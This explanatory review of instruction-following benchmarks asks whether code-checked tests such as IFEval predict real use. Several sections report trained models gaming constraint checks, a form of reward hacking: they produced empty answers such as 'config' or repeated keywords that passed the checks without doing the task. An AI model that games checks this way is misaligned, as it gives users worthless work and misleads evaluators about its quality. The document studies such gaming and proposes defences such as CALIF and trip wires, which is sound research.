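GPT-4 is 19 points ahead of Mistral on IFEval's prompts but only two points ahead on RealInstruct's. IFEval would have given a developer choosing between the two models in 2024 a much stronger reason to pick GPT-4 than RealInstruct would have. The grading may explain part of this contrast, though how much is unclear. A program graded IFEval and a model judge graded RealInstruct, and a lenient judge shrinks the measured gap between models.

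### How users word and combine their constraints

A test can include the right constraints but present them differently than users would. One important difference is the number of constraints in each prompt. In experiments by Lior and colleagues, models met about the same share of constraints however many a request contained, but they were less likely to meet all of them as the number rose. Requests had 3.25 constraints on average, and the strongest models met every constraint in only 70 to 75% of requests.

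*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* reports that models also complied with the same limit at different rates depending on its phrasing, such as a request for exactly eight words, for no more or fewer than eight, or to avoid any number other than eight. The same program checks all of these versions. IFEval's prompts vary in wording, but all of them were carefully edited, unlike the request for a summary "considering high school student".

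Real users also give contradictory instructions. Zhou and colleagues removed prompts with conflicting instructions from IFEval, which makes sense for a test where every prompt should be passable. Zhang and colleagues found that contradictory constraints were common in online logs and made them one of their ten categories. A model that receives such a prompt has to choose which constraint to drop or ask the user, and IFEval can't measure how well it handles that decision.

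Finally, users revise their instructions during a conversation. In one of Surge's examples, a user planning a weekend in Florida first says that she does not want to stay out past 8pm. Two messages later, she explains that she wants to be back at the hotel by then and moves a dinner reservation from 6:00 to 6:15. Because the drive takes 40 minutes, she now has to leave downtown by 7:20. IFEval cannot test this because each of its prompts is a single message, and RealInstruct and WildIFEval cannot because they keep only the user's first message.

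### What has changed since 2023

The conversations behind both datasets date from around 2023, and the researchers kept only English requests that did not involve code. The people who wrote the requests were also not typical users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to try out models, and Lior and colleagues noticed that some requests with many constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying something it should not. RealInstruct's users had chosen to share their conversations and may have picked the more elaborate or entertaining ones.

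More recent studies cover far more people but examine their requests in less detail. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. A request for a fact probably has fewer constraints on tone, length and format than a request for an essay. If so, such constraints may have become less common across ChatGPT messages.

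The same study found that in about two-thirds of writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to change a text they supply, for example by editing or translating it, rather than write a new one. Editing is the rarest type of constraint in WildIFEval, and none of IFEval's 25 types concerns changes to an existing text. The study counts messages and WildIFEval counts constraints, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the older datasets underrepresent constraints such as preserving the meaning of the original, which a program cannot check.

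Leaving out code matters more for some products than for others. Programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages in the OpenAI study, but the September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index* found that coding made up about 36% of Claude's use. Programs can test much of what people want from code by running it, so including these requests would raise the share of verifiable instructions, although the checks would be very different from checking for commas. The Anthropic report also found that the share of conversations in which users hand over a whole task, with little back-and-forth, grew from 27% to 39% in under a year. Users who delegate whole tasks have a reason to state more of their conditions in the first message.

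Neither company's study counts constraints, so RealInstruct's 6.3% is still the most direct measure of how much IFEval's list overlaps with what users ask. It is based on 302 instructions from the early days of ChatGPT.

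## Whether skill on the tested constraints carries over

A test can look nothing like real use and still predict performance there. People who can read the small letters on an eye chart, for example, can usually read road signs too.

IFEval scores could predict how well models do on other constraints, or only which models do better. In the first case, a model that meets 95% of IFEval's constraints would meet about 95% of other constraints too. In the second, the model that scores higher on IFEval would also score higher on other constraints, but its IFEval score wouldn't indicate how high. Knowing which model is better is enough for a developer choosing between two, but not for one who wants to know how often a product will fail its users.

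### New constraints that code can check

IFBench tests how well models follow unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They asked users of language models what constraints they had tried, wrote others by hand to cover skills such as counting and copying, and kept those that a Python function could check. They then added the resulting 58 constraint types to WildChat requests that had been held back from public release, so models could not have trained on those requests. Annotators checked that each request and constraint made sense together. The final benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, and it uses strict and loose accuracy for grading, as IFEval does.

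By then many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%, though OpenAI's o3 did better. Newer open models score in a similar range. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven of them on IFBench with reasoning turned off, and their strict prompt-level scores ranged from 28.3% for Qwen3.5 4B to 51.0% for Gemma 4 31B. These figures probably understate what the models can do, because reasoning helps considerably with constraints of this kind.

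Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they have learned its 25 types of constraint rather than a general skill. Developers do train on these types. Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model describes training data that combines instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. Zhou and Shbita (2026) point out in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that one of the Tülu 3 training sets follows IFEval's structure. But IFBench is also harder by design, with constraints such as writing two statements for every question, so even a model with a fully general skill would score lower on it. The drop from 80% to 50% therefore shows that IFEval scores do not carry over to IFBench, but not how much of the drop comes from overfitting.

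### Training on some constraints and testing on others

Training experiments give better evidence of overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with RLVR, using IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench. In one series of runs, they included all 29 new types and added between five and 25 of IFEval's. The model did best on IFEval when it was trained on all 25, but the number made less difference to its IFBench score. Much of the benefit of training on IFEval's constraints was therefore specific to IFEval.

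Skill did not carry over fully even within one type of constraint. In another experiment, a model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, and the ranges for other constraints were shifted similarly. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

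The researchers also left whole groups of constraints out of training. Omitting length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while omitting letter case or format constraints barely affected it. This may reflect the starting model's abilities more than which skills are general. Before training, the model already met 94% of IFEval's format constraints but only 69% of its length constraints, so it had more to learn about length. The same model met only 35% of the constraints that IFBench classes as format.

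The table shows four models from these experiments. All descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so differences in size cannot explain the results.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR on 31,751 prompts that other models could satisfy | 89.7 | 30.6 |
| Tülu 3 after the main RLVR training | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base model after RLVR, with reasoning | 88.2 | 54.1 |

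Some skill carries over, since the main training raised the IFBench score by 19 points without using any of IFBench's constraints. But IFEval scores are a poor guide to how much carries over. The two trained Tülu models are less than three points apart on IFEval and 14 apart on IFBench. Of the three trained models, the Llama model has the lowest IFEval score but the highest IFBench score, perhaps because it reasons before it answers.

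### The same constraints in different words

A milder test of whether skill carries over keeps a prompt's meaning nearly the same and changes its details. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) introduces IFEval++, which adds automatically generated "cousin prompts" with small differences and uses code to help check that they are valid. Across 46 models, success on one prompt often did not extend to its cousins. According to Zhou and Shbita, scores in the study fell by up to 61.8% after changes such as reordering the instructions or rephrasing the constraints.

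That figure is the largest drop, so a typical model lost less. Part of such a drop can also come from requiring a model to pass every version of a prompt. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each of ten versions will pass all ten only about 60% of the time, even though it is no worse at any one version. Users still care about this kind of reliability because they don't know which wording the model handles best. An IFEval score gives the pass rate for one wording of each prompt.

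### More constraints and longer conversations

ComplexIF, the test that Xu and colleagues built, places constraints in conversations. It has two parts, or splits. The verifiable split has 1,245 tasks that use 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types, with one to three constraints and four to ten user messages per task. The rubric split has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as a persona or a scope, modelled on prompts from AdvancedIF. Model judges grade most of these requirements, and code checks the rest. In both splits, the model receives a conversation with the earlier answers already written, and only its final answer is graded. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every requirement in at least one of up to eight attempts.

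The table gives the share of tasks on which each model met every requirement, for the seven best of the 14 models.

| Model | Verifiable split (%) | Rubric split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 69.7 |

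Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on the constraints that code can check, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads on the rubrics. Two of the published examples show how the skills differ. One required exact control over single words, because the last word of each sentence in a poem had to become the first word of the next. Opus failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The other required the model to recognize when a standing instruction applied. Its system prompt said that the model's knowledge of social media trends stopped in early 2023 and that it should admit this if asked about anything later. Gemini instead gave confident advice about what was popular in June 2024.

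Models also scored much lower on the verifiable split, where they met 37.5% of individual constraints on average, than on the rubric split, where they met 90.6% of individual requirements. A low score on contrived constraints can therefore go with a high score on ordinary ones. For example, one IFBench constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The 12 models other than the two Gemini models failed all 369 attempts at it, which is very little evidence of whether they can write for a given audience.

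Pass rates fell fairly steadily as constraints were added. The average model passed 33.4% of verifiable tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. For most models, the pass rate with three constraints was about a third of the rate with one, whether they started at 16% or at 41%. For the two Gemini models, it was about half. As Lior and colleagues found with users' requests, individual constraints did not become harder to meet as their number rose. If failures were independent, a model that meets a share $q$ of constraints would pass a task with $k$ of them with probability $q^k$. All 14 models did slightly better than this, by about three percentage points with two constraints and six with three, because failures tended to cluster in the same hard tasks. A score on single constraints is therefore a reasonable guide to performance on several constraints of the same kind.

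In ComplexIF, conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten user messages. *SEQUOR* found a large effect over 50 turns, using constraints from real chats and a model judge that checks every answer against all the constraints in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns, on average over 11 models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

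| Constraints in the conversation | Average fall (points) | Best model's fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One, set at the start | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three, set at the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| One at the start, a second and third ten turns apart | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The 65-point fall overstates the effect of length because it compares one constraint at the start with three at the end. The 37.5-point fall is a fairer measure because it had three constraints throughout. Some models may also have no longer had access to the original instruction, since the researchers dropped the oldest messages whenever a conversation exceeded the model's context window. This cannot explain the result for the random mixture, where every active constraint appeared within the previous 15 turns.

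The two tests may show different effects of conversation length because SEQUOR's conversations are much longer, or because the earlier answers come from different sources. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier answers, and in the poem example they all follow the rules, so the tested model has good examples to imitate. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own answers, so one mistake may make another more likely.

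Persistence does not always increase with model size. With a single constraint, Qwen3 4B lost 12.5 points over the conversation, while Gemma 3 27B lost 40.

### What agreement between rankings can show

Evidence that the order carries over comes from WildIFEval, the set of real requests from Chatbot Arena. Lior and colleagues ranked models by their scores on it and compared the ranking with those from established benchmarks, using Kendall's tau. To calculate tau, one takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both tests favor the same one. With $C$ pairs on which the tests agree, $D$ on which they disagree, and $n$ models,

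$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Between WildIFEval and IFEval it was 0.90, so if there were no ties, the two tests put 95% of model pairs in the same order. That is close agreement for tests with such different constraints and graders. However, the IFEval scores came from developers' own reports, and their settings may have differed.

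But the 14 models in the study ran from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Large models beat very small ones at almost everything, so nearly any two sensible tests would rank such a group in much the same way. The study's other comparisons support this objection:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tau with WildIFEval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge across many subjects | 0.96 |
| GPQA | hard science questions | 0.93 |
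| IFEval | instruction following, checked by code | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 0.87 |
| ARC-C | school science questions | 0.82 |

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, predicted the WildIFEval ranking at least as well as IFEval did. The correlation was 0.96 for MMLU and 0.90 for IFEval, but with 14 models that gap amounts to about three pairs, which is too few to show that MMLU is the better predictor. Still, IFEval's correlation is not evidence that it measures anything relevant to users' constraints beyond general ability.

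A high tau can also hide disagreement about the best models. Take five invented models:

| Model | Code-checked test | Real instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 72 |
| B | 94 | 78 |
| C | 80 | 65 |
| D | 62 | 48 |
| E | 45 | 30 |

The tests agree on nine of the ten pairs, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. They disagree on A and B, the only models a developer who wants the best would seriously consider, and the code-checked test wrongly ranks A above B. Adding nine weaker models that both tests rank alike would raise tau to 0.98 without correcting that error.

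ComplexIF shows the same pattern with real models. Xu and colleagues report that model rankings on its two splits agree closely, with a Spearman correlation (another measure of how alike two rankings are) of 0.92. The tau calculated from their scores is 0.77 for all 14 models but only 0.24 for the seven best. The two splits order 13 of the 21 pairs among those seven the same way, where chance would give about half. Some of these models are nearly tied, so noise accounts for part of the disagreement. The agreement across all 14 models may also be somewhat inflated, because the proprietary models used reasoning on both splits and most of the open models did not. When the researchers turned reasoning on for Qwen3.5 27B, its score on the verifiable split rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, above that of Claude Opus 4.6.

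WildIFEval's results for separate types of constraint support the same conclusion. Lior and colleagues ranked the models on each type and found that most of the rankings agreed. The ranking for persona and role agreed closely with the one for style and tone but much less with most others. Code can usually check length but not persona or style, and the ranking for length differed most from the rankings for those two.

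### A model that a judge trained

In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities. Both versions started from the same model, which scored 80.2 on IFEval. One went through RLVR, with code checks for the instruction-following prompts, and reached 85.8. For the other, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a model judge scored how helpful they were, and training favored the best answer over the worst. This version reached 86.1, although no program checked any constraint during its training.

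The difference of 0.3 points amounts to fewer than two of IFEval's 541 prompts, so the methods effectively tied. On Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns and several languages, code-based training scored slightly higher, 83.0 against 81.4. Using both methods, one after the other, gave the best results, 89.6 on IFEval and 84.5 on Multi-IF.

This is evidence that skill carries over, but in the opposite direction from the premise. Training the model to give answers that a judge finds helpful also improved its performance on code-checked constraints, so the two skills must overlap. The extent of the overlap is less clear. The starting model had already trained on IFEval's types of constraint, and some prompts in the judge-based training included formatting constraints, so that training may have mainly encouraged the model to use what it already knew. The experiment also does not show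 whether gains from code-based training would extend to instructions about tone or audience.

### The comparisons that the premise supports

Skill on the tested constraints best predicts how models rank on real instructions when the models differ greatly in ability. If one model scores 50% on IFEval and another 90%, the second will very probably follow users' instructions better too, although a knowledge test would probably rank them the same way. Even then, the size of the gap on IFEval is an unreliable guide to the gap on real instructions. GPT-4 led Mistral 7B by a wide margin on IFEval but only barely on RealInstruct.

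The evidence gives little reason to trust IFEval's ranking of models with similar ability, particularly near the top of the table or when only one of their developers has trained on IFEval's types of constraint. A gain between two versions of the same model is informative only if its developer knows what the new version was trained on. The score itself does not reliably predict performance elsewhere. A model that scores 95% on IFEval may meet half of IFBench's constraints, nine in ten of the requirements in a rubric, or far fewer of a user's constraints by the fiftieth turn than at the first.

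## Whether meeting the constraints amounts to a good answer

Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model from 2026, a request from IFBench without its constraint. The model wrote a substantive explanation, which model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added the constraint that the answer must include exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program counted five numbers and gave the answer full credit, but the judges' rating fell to 2.00. This answer would be useless even if users set exactly the constraints in IFBench and skill on them carried over perfectly to real requests.

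The researchers made the same comparison for a group of frontier models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's own programs, using loose prompt-level accuracy. They measured response quality by averaging scores from three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which saw the request and the answer but not the constraint. The models answered each request with and without its constraint, which shows whether a poor answer is due to a weak model or to the constraint.

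All the models did well on the requests without constraints, but the quality of their answers fell when constraints were added. It fell most for the models that satisfied the constraints most often, so the models that did best on IFBench tended to give the worst answers to the requests themselves.

IFEval ignores content in the same way. Zhou and Shbita scored a baseline that outputs the same fixed string, such as "AAA", for every prompt. It got 17.55, not far below the 19.72 of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One IFEval prompt, for example, calls for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation, that uses the letter "i" no more than twice. The program only counts the i's, so any single letter passes. In practice, IFEval's scale therefore starts nearer 18 than 0. The baseline shows that IFEval can't detect a bad answer that meets the constraints. It doesn't show that current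 models answer badly, since no fixed string could reach their scores.

### What training on the checks does

The fixed string passes by luck, but RLVR can teach a model to produce answers like it. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this in their Tülu 3 model. The table compares its IFEval and IFBench scores with its scores on AlpacaEval 2, which a model judge grades.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
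|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RLVR with code checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After RLVR with code checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks alone lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by more than a third. Its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so it had not become much worse at everything.

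In one published example, a model was asked to solve a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response had to be at least 972 words long, use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords and highlight at least six passages. The model did not attempt the problem. It printed the five required words in bold over and over, and each repetition helped meet the length, keyword and highlighting constraints at once.

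Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model, which is a model trained on people's preferences to score how good an answer is. With $V$ as the reward from the code checks and $S$ as the reward model's score, the mixed reward $F$ is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. An answer that passes at least one check gains a point if the reward model scores it above the threshold and loses half a point otherwise. An answer that passes no checks gains nothing from a high reward-model score.

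This recovered about 10 of the 12 points lost on AlpacaEval, but the model kept less than half of its gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. Some of the difference may come from the length of training, since the researchers report results for the mixed version after 1,100 steps. Apart from that, much of the model's gain on the code-checked tests seems to have depended on answers that the reward model scored poorly.

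The same thing has happened outside research. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech trained a model that now handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. Failures to follow instructions or formats made up 37.9% of the errors in its production traffic, so the company had a practical reason to train on code checks. The model soon learned to write minimal, empty answers that passed them.

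T-Tech's remedy was also a reward model, but with a separate threshold for each prompt. An answer that passes the checks is penalized if it scores below the average for a stronger model's answers to the same prompt. With this correction, the model's score on a Russian version of IFEval rose from 0.787 to 0.827. Its score on an in-house comparison drawn from the company's traffic fell from 66.0 to 64.3, although it improved on a public test of Russian chat. The company then merged this model with two others, which it had trained for general chat and for calling software tools. The merged model scored 69.6 on the in-house comparison.

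These researchers trained intensively on code checks, and a developer who mixes code checks with other tasks might do less harm. This can be tested with OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, because its developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The earlier versions had just finished direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of earlier and later versions on IFBench. In all three, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses.

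The developers' own figures for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model agree. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that between the DPO version and the final one, scores rose from 36.3 to 39.7 on IFBench and from 87.3 to 88.8 on IFEval, but fell from 69.7 to 59.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The last stage of training also covered other tasks, so the code checks may not have caused the whole fall.

Training on code checks can also help with constraints that no program can check. In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B using only constraints that code can check. Its score rose from 44 to 49 on CFBench and from 61.4 to 69.0 on FollowBench, two tests that include constraints on style and content. But in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, plain RLVR lowered Tülu 3's FollowBench score from 65.3 to 58.9.

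The amount of training may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues used about 4,900 prompts with code-checked constraints, while Yoon and colleagues used 95,373 and went through them three or four times. A little training on the checks may mostly teach a model to pay attention to constraints, while much more may mostly teach it shortcuts. But the teams also used different models and data, and neither varied the amount of training to test this explanation.

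### The term that the check leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a reward from code checks leads to empty answers. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. An ideal model would prefer answers that are probable given both the request and the constraints. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors that depend on the answer:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(y \mid x) \times p(c \mid x, y).$$

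The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The factor left out, $1/p(c \mid x)$, is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximizes

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraints, which a program can check. The second measures how probable the answer would be if the user had sent only the request. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," meets every constraint but scores very low on the second term, because it is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. A reward from code checks includes only the first term.

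Developers usually give RLVR some protection against this by adding KL regularization, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to preserve Qwen3 1.7B's response quality, training raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

The obvious repair is to reward the missing term directly. The starting model can supply an estimate of it, the average log-probability per token of the answer given the request alone:

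$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. But predictable text is not always good, and the model learned to repeat itself. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than under plain RLVR.

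The researchers' own method, CALIF, rewards answers whose predictability falls within a range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The researchers calculate $\ell$ for both answers, always given the request alone. The value for the constrained answer, $\ell_0$, is the lower limit, and the value for the unconstrained answer, $\ell_1$, is the upper limit. If $r$ is the share of constraints that a new answer meets and $\ell$ is its own average log-probability, then

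$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0, \\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

An answer within the range that meets no constraints also gets zero. The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, there is no bonus, and only answers above $\ell_1$ lose their reward.

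Suppose the request is to explain computer science to a high school student, with at most 100 words and no commas, and the limits are $\ell_0 = -1.5$ and $\ell_1 = -1.0$. Three invented answers would earn these rewards:

| Answer | Constraints met | $\ell$ | Plain RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single word "Computing" | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A clear explanation in 80 words without commas | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
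| "Computers are useful." repeated 20 times | 2 of 2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Plain RLVR gives all these answers the same reward. CALIF gives the explanation the highest reward and the repetition none. The single word keeps its full reward but misses the bonus, which matters because training favors answers that score above their group's average. If a group contains just the single word and the explanation, the average is 1.05, and only the explanation is above it.

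However, if the clear explanation contained one comma, it would meet only one of the two constraints and score 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, well below the single word's 1.0. With a bonus this small, CALIF scores a full answer above an empty one only if the full answer does about as well on the checks. A larger bonus would change that, and the researchers report that response quality held up at every value of $\alpha$ they tried, from 0.001 to 1.

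They tested CALIF on Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning, and on Tülu 3 8B. The table gives averages over these five set-ups on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of quality.

| | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| After plain RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| After RLVR with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept response quality at its starting level, but it raised constraint satisfaction less than half as much as plain RLVR did. CALIF needed both its upper and lower limits to maintain quality. For Qwen3 1.7B, quality was 4.01 with the full method, 3.51 without the upper limit, and 2.16 without the lower limit. The last score was no better than plain RLVR's.

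The gains extended to tests with rubrics. The researchers used AdvancedIF, FollowBench and a third test, ComplexBench. Nine measures across five set-ups gave 45 comparisons with the starting models. Plain RLVR improved on the starting model in 14 of them, and CALIF in 40. Several of the measures score the same answers in different ways, so the comparisons amount to far fewer than 45 independent results.

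ComplexBench's "utility" measure, which covers whether an answer is useful and factually correct, comes closest to measuring response quality. Plain RLVR lowered it in all five set-ups, by 0.7 to 10.2 points. CALIF changed it only slightly, raising it in two set-ups and lowering it in three. CALIF therefore seems to prevent most of the damage to answer quality, while its improvements come mainly from meeting more of the stated requirements.

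### Whether lower quality is the price of obedience

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. One of IFBench's 58 constraint types tells the model to output a given sentence and "ignore all other requests". Another tells it to repeat the request with the first word changed and not to answer it. A model that obeys deserves full marks for following instructions, but judges who see only the request will give its response a low rating. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid conflicts between the request and the constraint, but these types are still on their published list.

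Less extreme constraints can also lower quality. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, and a one-sentence summary whose words must begin with successive letters of the alphabet. The best summary that follows the alphabet rule will be worse than the best summary written without it. Yoon and colleagues found that plain RLVR brought both the largest gains in constraint satisfaction and the largest losses in quality on constraints about individual words, such as the alphabet rule. This is what one would expect if following such constraints itself lowers quality. That tradeoff could also explain at least part of why the frontier models that followed constraints best lost the most quality.

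It cannot explain why plain RLVR lowers the quality of answers to prompts that the model could already handle. When both the starting model's answer and the trained model's answer passed the checks, quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points. In one published example, a user asks what a piece of Python code does, with the constraint that no word may appear more than five times. The starting model gave a three-sentence explanation, which passed and got a rating of 7. After plain RLVR, the whole answer was "config", which also passed but got a rating of 1.

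On prompts where the starting model failed the constraint checks and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points under plain RLVR but by only 0.28 under CALIF. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list that used "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The model trained with plain RLVR listed the four words with the right marks but no definitions, while the CALIF model used the marks and defined all four. The 0.28 figure probably understates how much meeting the constraints lowers quality, because CALIF models pass fewer prompts and may fail the ones where quality would drop most.

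A more direct test uses only constraints that a good answer is known to satisfy. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and kept those that each model got right. They took five constraints from each correct answer, such as its length, a keyword it contained and the method it used, then gave the model the same problem with these constraints added. The model's first answer already met all five, so the constraints could not require a worse one.

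The models still got many of the problems wrong the second time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models, kept an average of 91.4% of its successes across the three areas. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but kept only 50.8% of its successes in programming.

Some of this loss is unrelated to the constraints, because a model may fail a problem on a second attempt for other reasons. Qi and colleagues also gave six of the models longer paraphrases of the mathematics problems without constraints, and the models still solved 93% to 98% of the problems they had solved before. With constraints, they solved 87% to 91%, a difference of three to eight percentage points for each model. Constraints therefore do reduce performance on mathematics, but by less than the full loss.

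These results do not rule out a milder objection, that satisfying a constraint on purpose may take effort that would otherwise go into the answer, even if a good answer that meets the constraint exists. A model that happens to write 143 words has not shown that it can aim for 143 words and solve the problem at the same time. Any such loss would be a weakness of current models that better training could reduce. For most constraints that people set in practice, such as a word limit or a friendly tone, good answers that meet them plainly exist.

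### How much depends on the judges

Most of the evidence that code-checked tests miss bad answers comes from model judges, which researchers built the tests partly to avoid. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings of quality. They prompt the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and a strict constraint may leave less room for the last two. Plain RLVR also made answers much shorter, from 485 tokens to 152 for Qwen3 1.7B, so a judge biased toward long answers would exaggerate the loss in quality.

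Length cannot fully explain the result, because directly rewarding predictability produced repetitive answers that were the longest and rated lowest. The result also does not depend on one judge or one way of asking. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate answers against the request alone, and it also preferred the model from before RLVR. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the CALIF and plain RLVR answers side by side, in both orders, and counted a win only if the verdict stayed the same. CALIF won 1,065 of the 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest. A reader can also see without a model judge that the answer "config" does not explain a piece of code.

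Programs can also detect some empty answers. *IFDECORATOR* uses "trip wires", which are prompts chosen to elicit a known shortcut and rules that detect it. For example, when the prompt is for a blog title in double angle brackets, a rule catches the literal answer "<<title>>". Other rules look for dummy lists, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The trip wires do not affect the reward, so training does not teach the model to avoid them.

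When Qwen2.5 7B trained on code checks alone, it took a shortcut on as many as 65.7% of trip-wire prompts. In the main comparison, adding the model check on the user's intent cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. The true rates may be higher, because trip wires can only detect shortcuts people have thought of.

Qi and colleagues also avoided model judges, but they did so because their problems have right or wrong answers. In one experiment, they required eight models to solve mathematics problems using one to 16 keywords from the models' own earlier correct solutions. On average, the models satisfied more than 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. A program that checked only for the keywords would have passed many of the wrong solutions.

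## Why open-ended instructions resist automatic grading

In mathematics, a program that compares the final number with the right one can catch many wrong solutions that a keyword counter misses. For much of what users ask, no similar improvement is possible, and the reason depends on the instruction. The table shows six difficulties, each with an instruction, a program one might try, and two invented answers that the program would grade wrongly.

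| Difficulty | Instruction | Program | Bad answer it passes | Good answer it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | write with a funny tone | look for "haha" or a laughing emoji | a dull paragraph ending in "haha" | a deadpan story |
| Unclear scope | give detailed reasoning but do not overexplain | accept 150 to 300 words | 200 words of repetition | a complete 90-word answer to an easy question |
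| Unstated requirement | "I'm vegetarian; suggest three restaurants" | count three names and reject the word "meat" | three steakhouses | three vegetarian places, one described as "meat-free" |
| Many good answers | write a short story about a small publishing company | require many words in common with a sample story | the sample story with its sentences shuffled | an original story with other characters |
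| Conditions that depend on one another | describe a painting in English if it shows an animal, otherwise in Chinese | accept text entirely in English or entirely in Chinese | an English description of the Mona Lisa | a Chinese description that gives the title in Italian |
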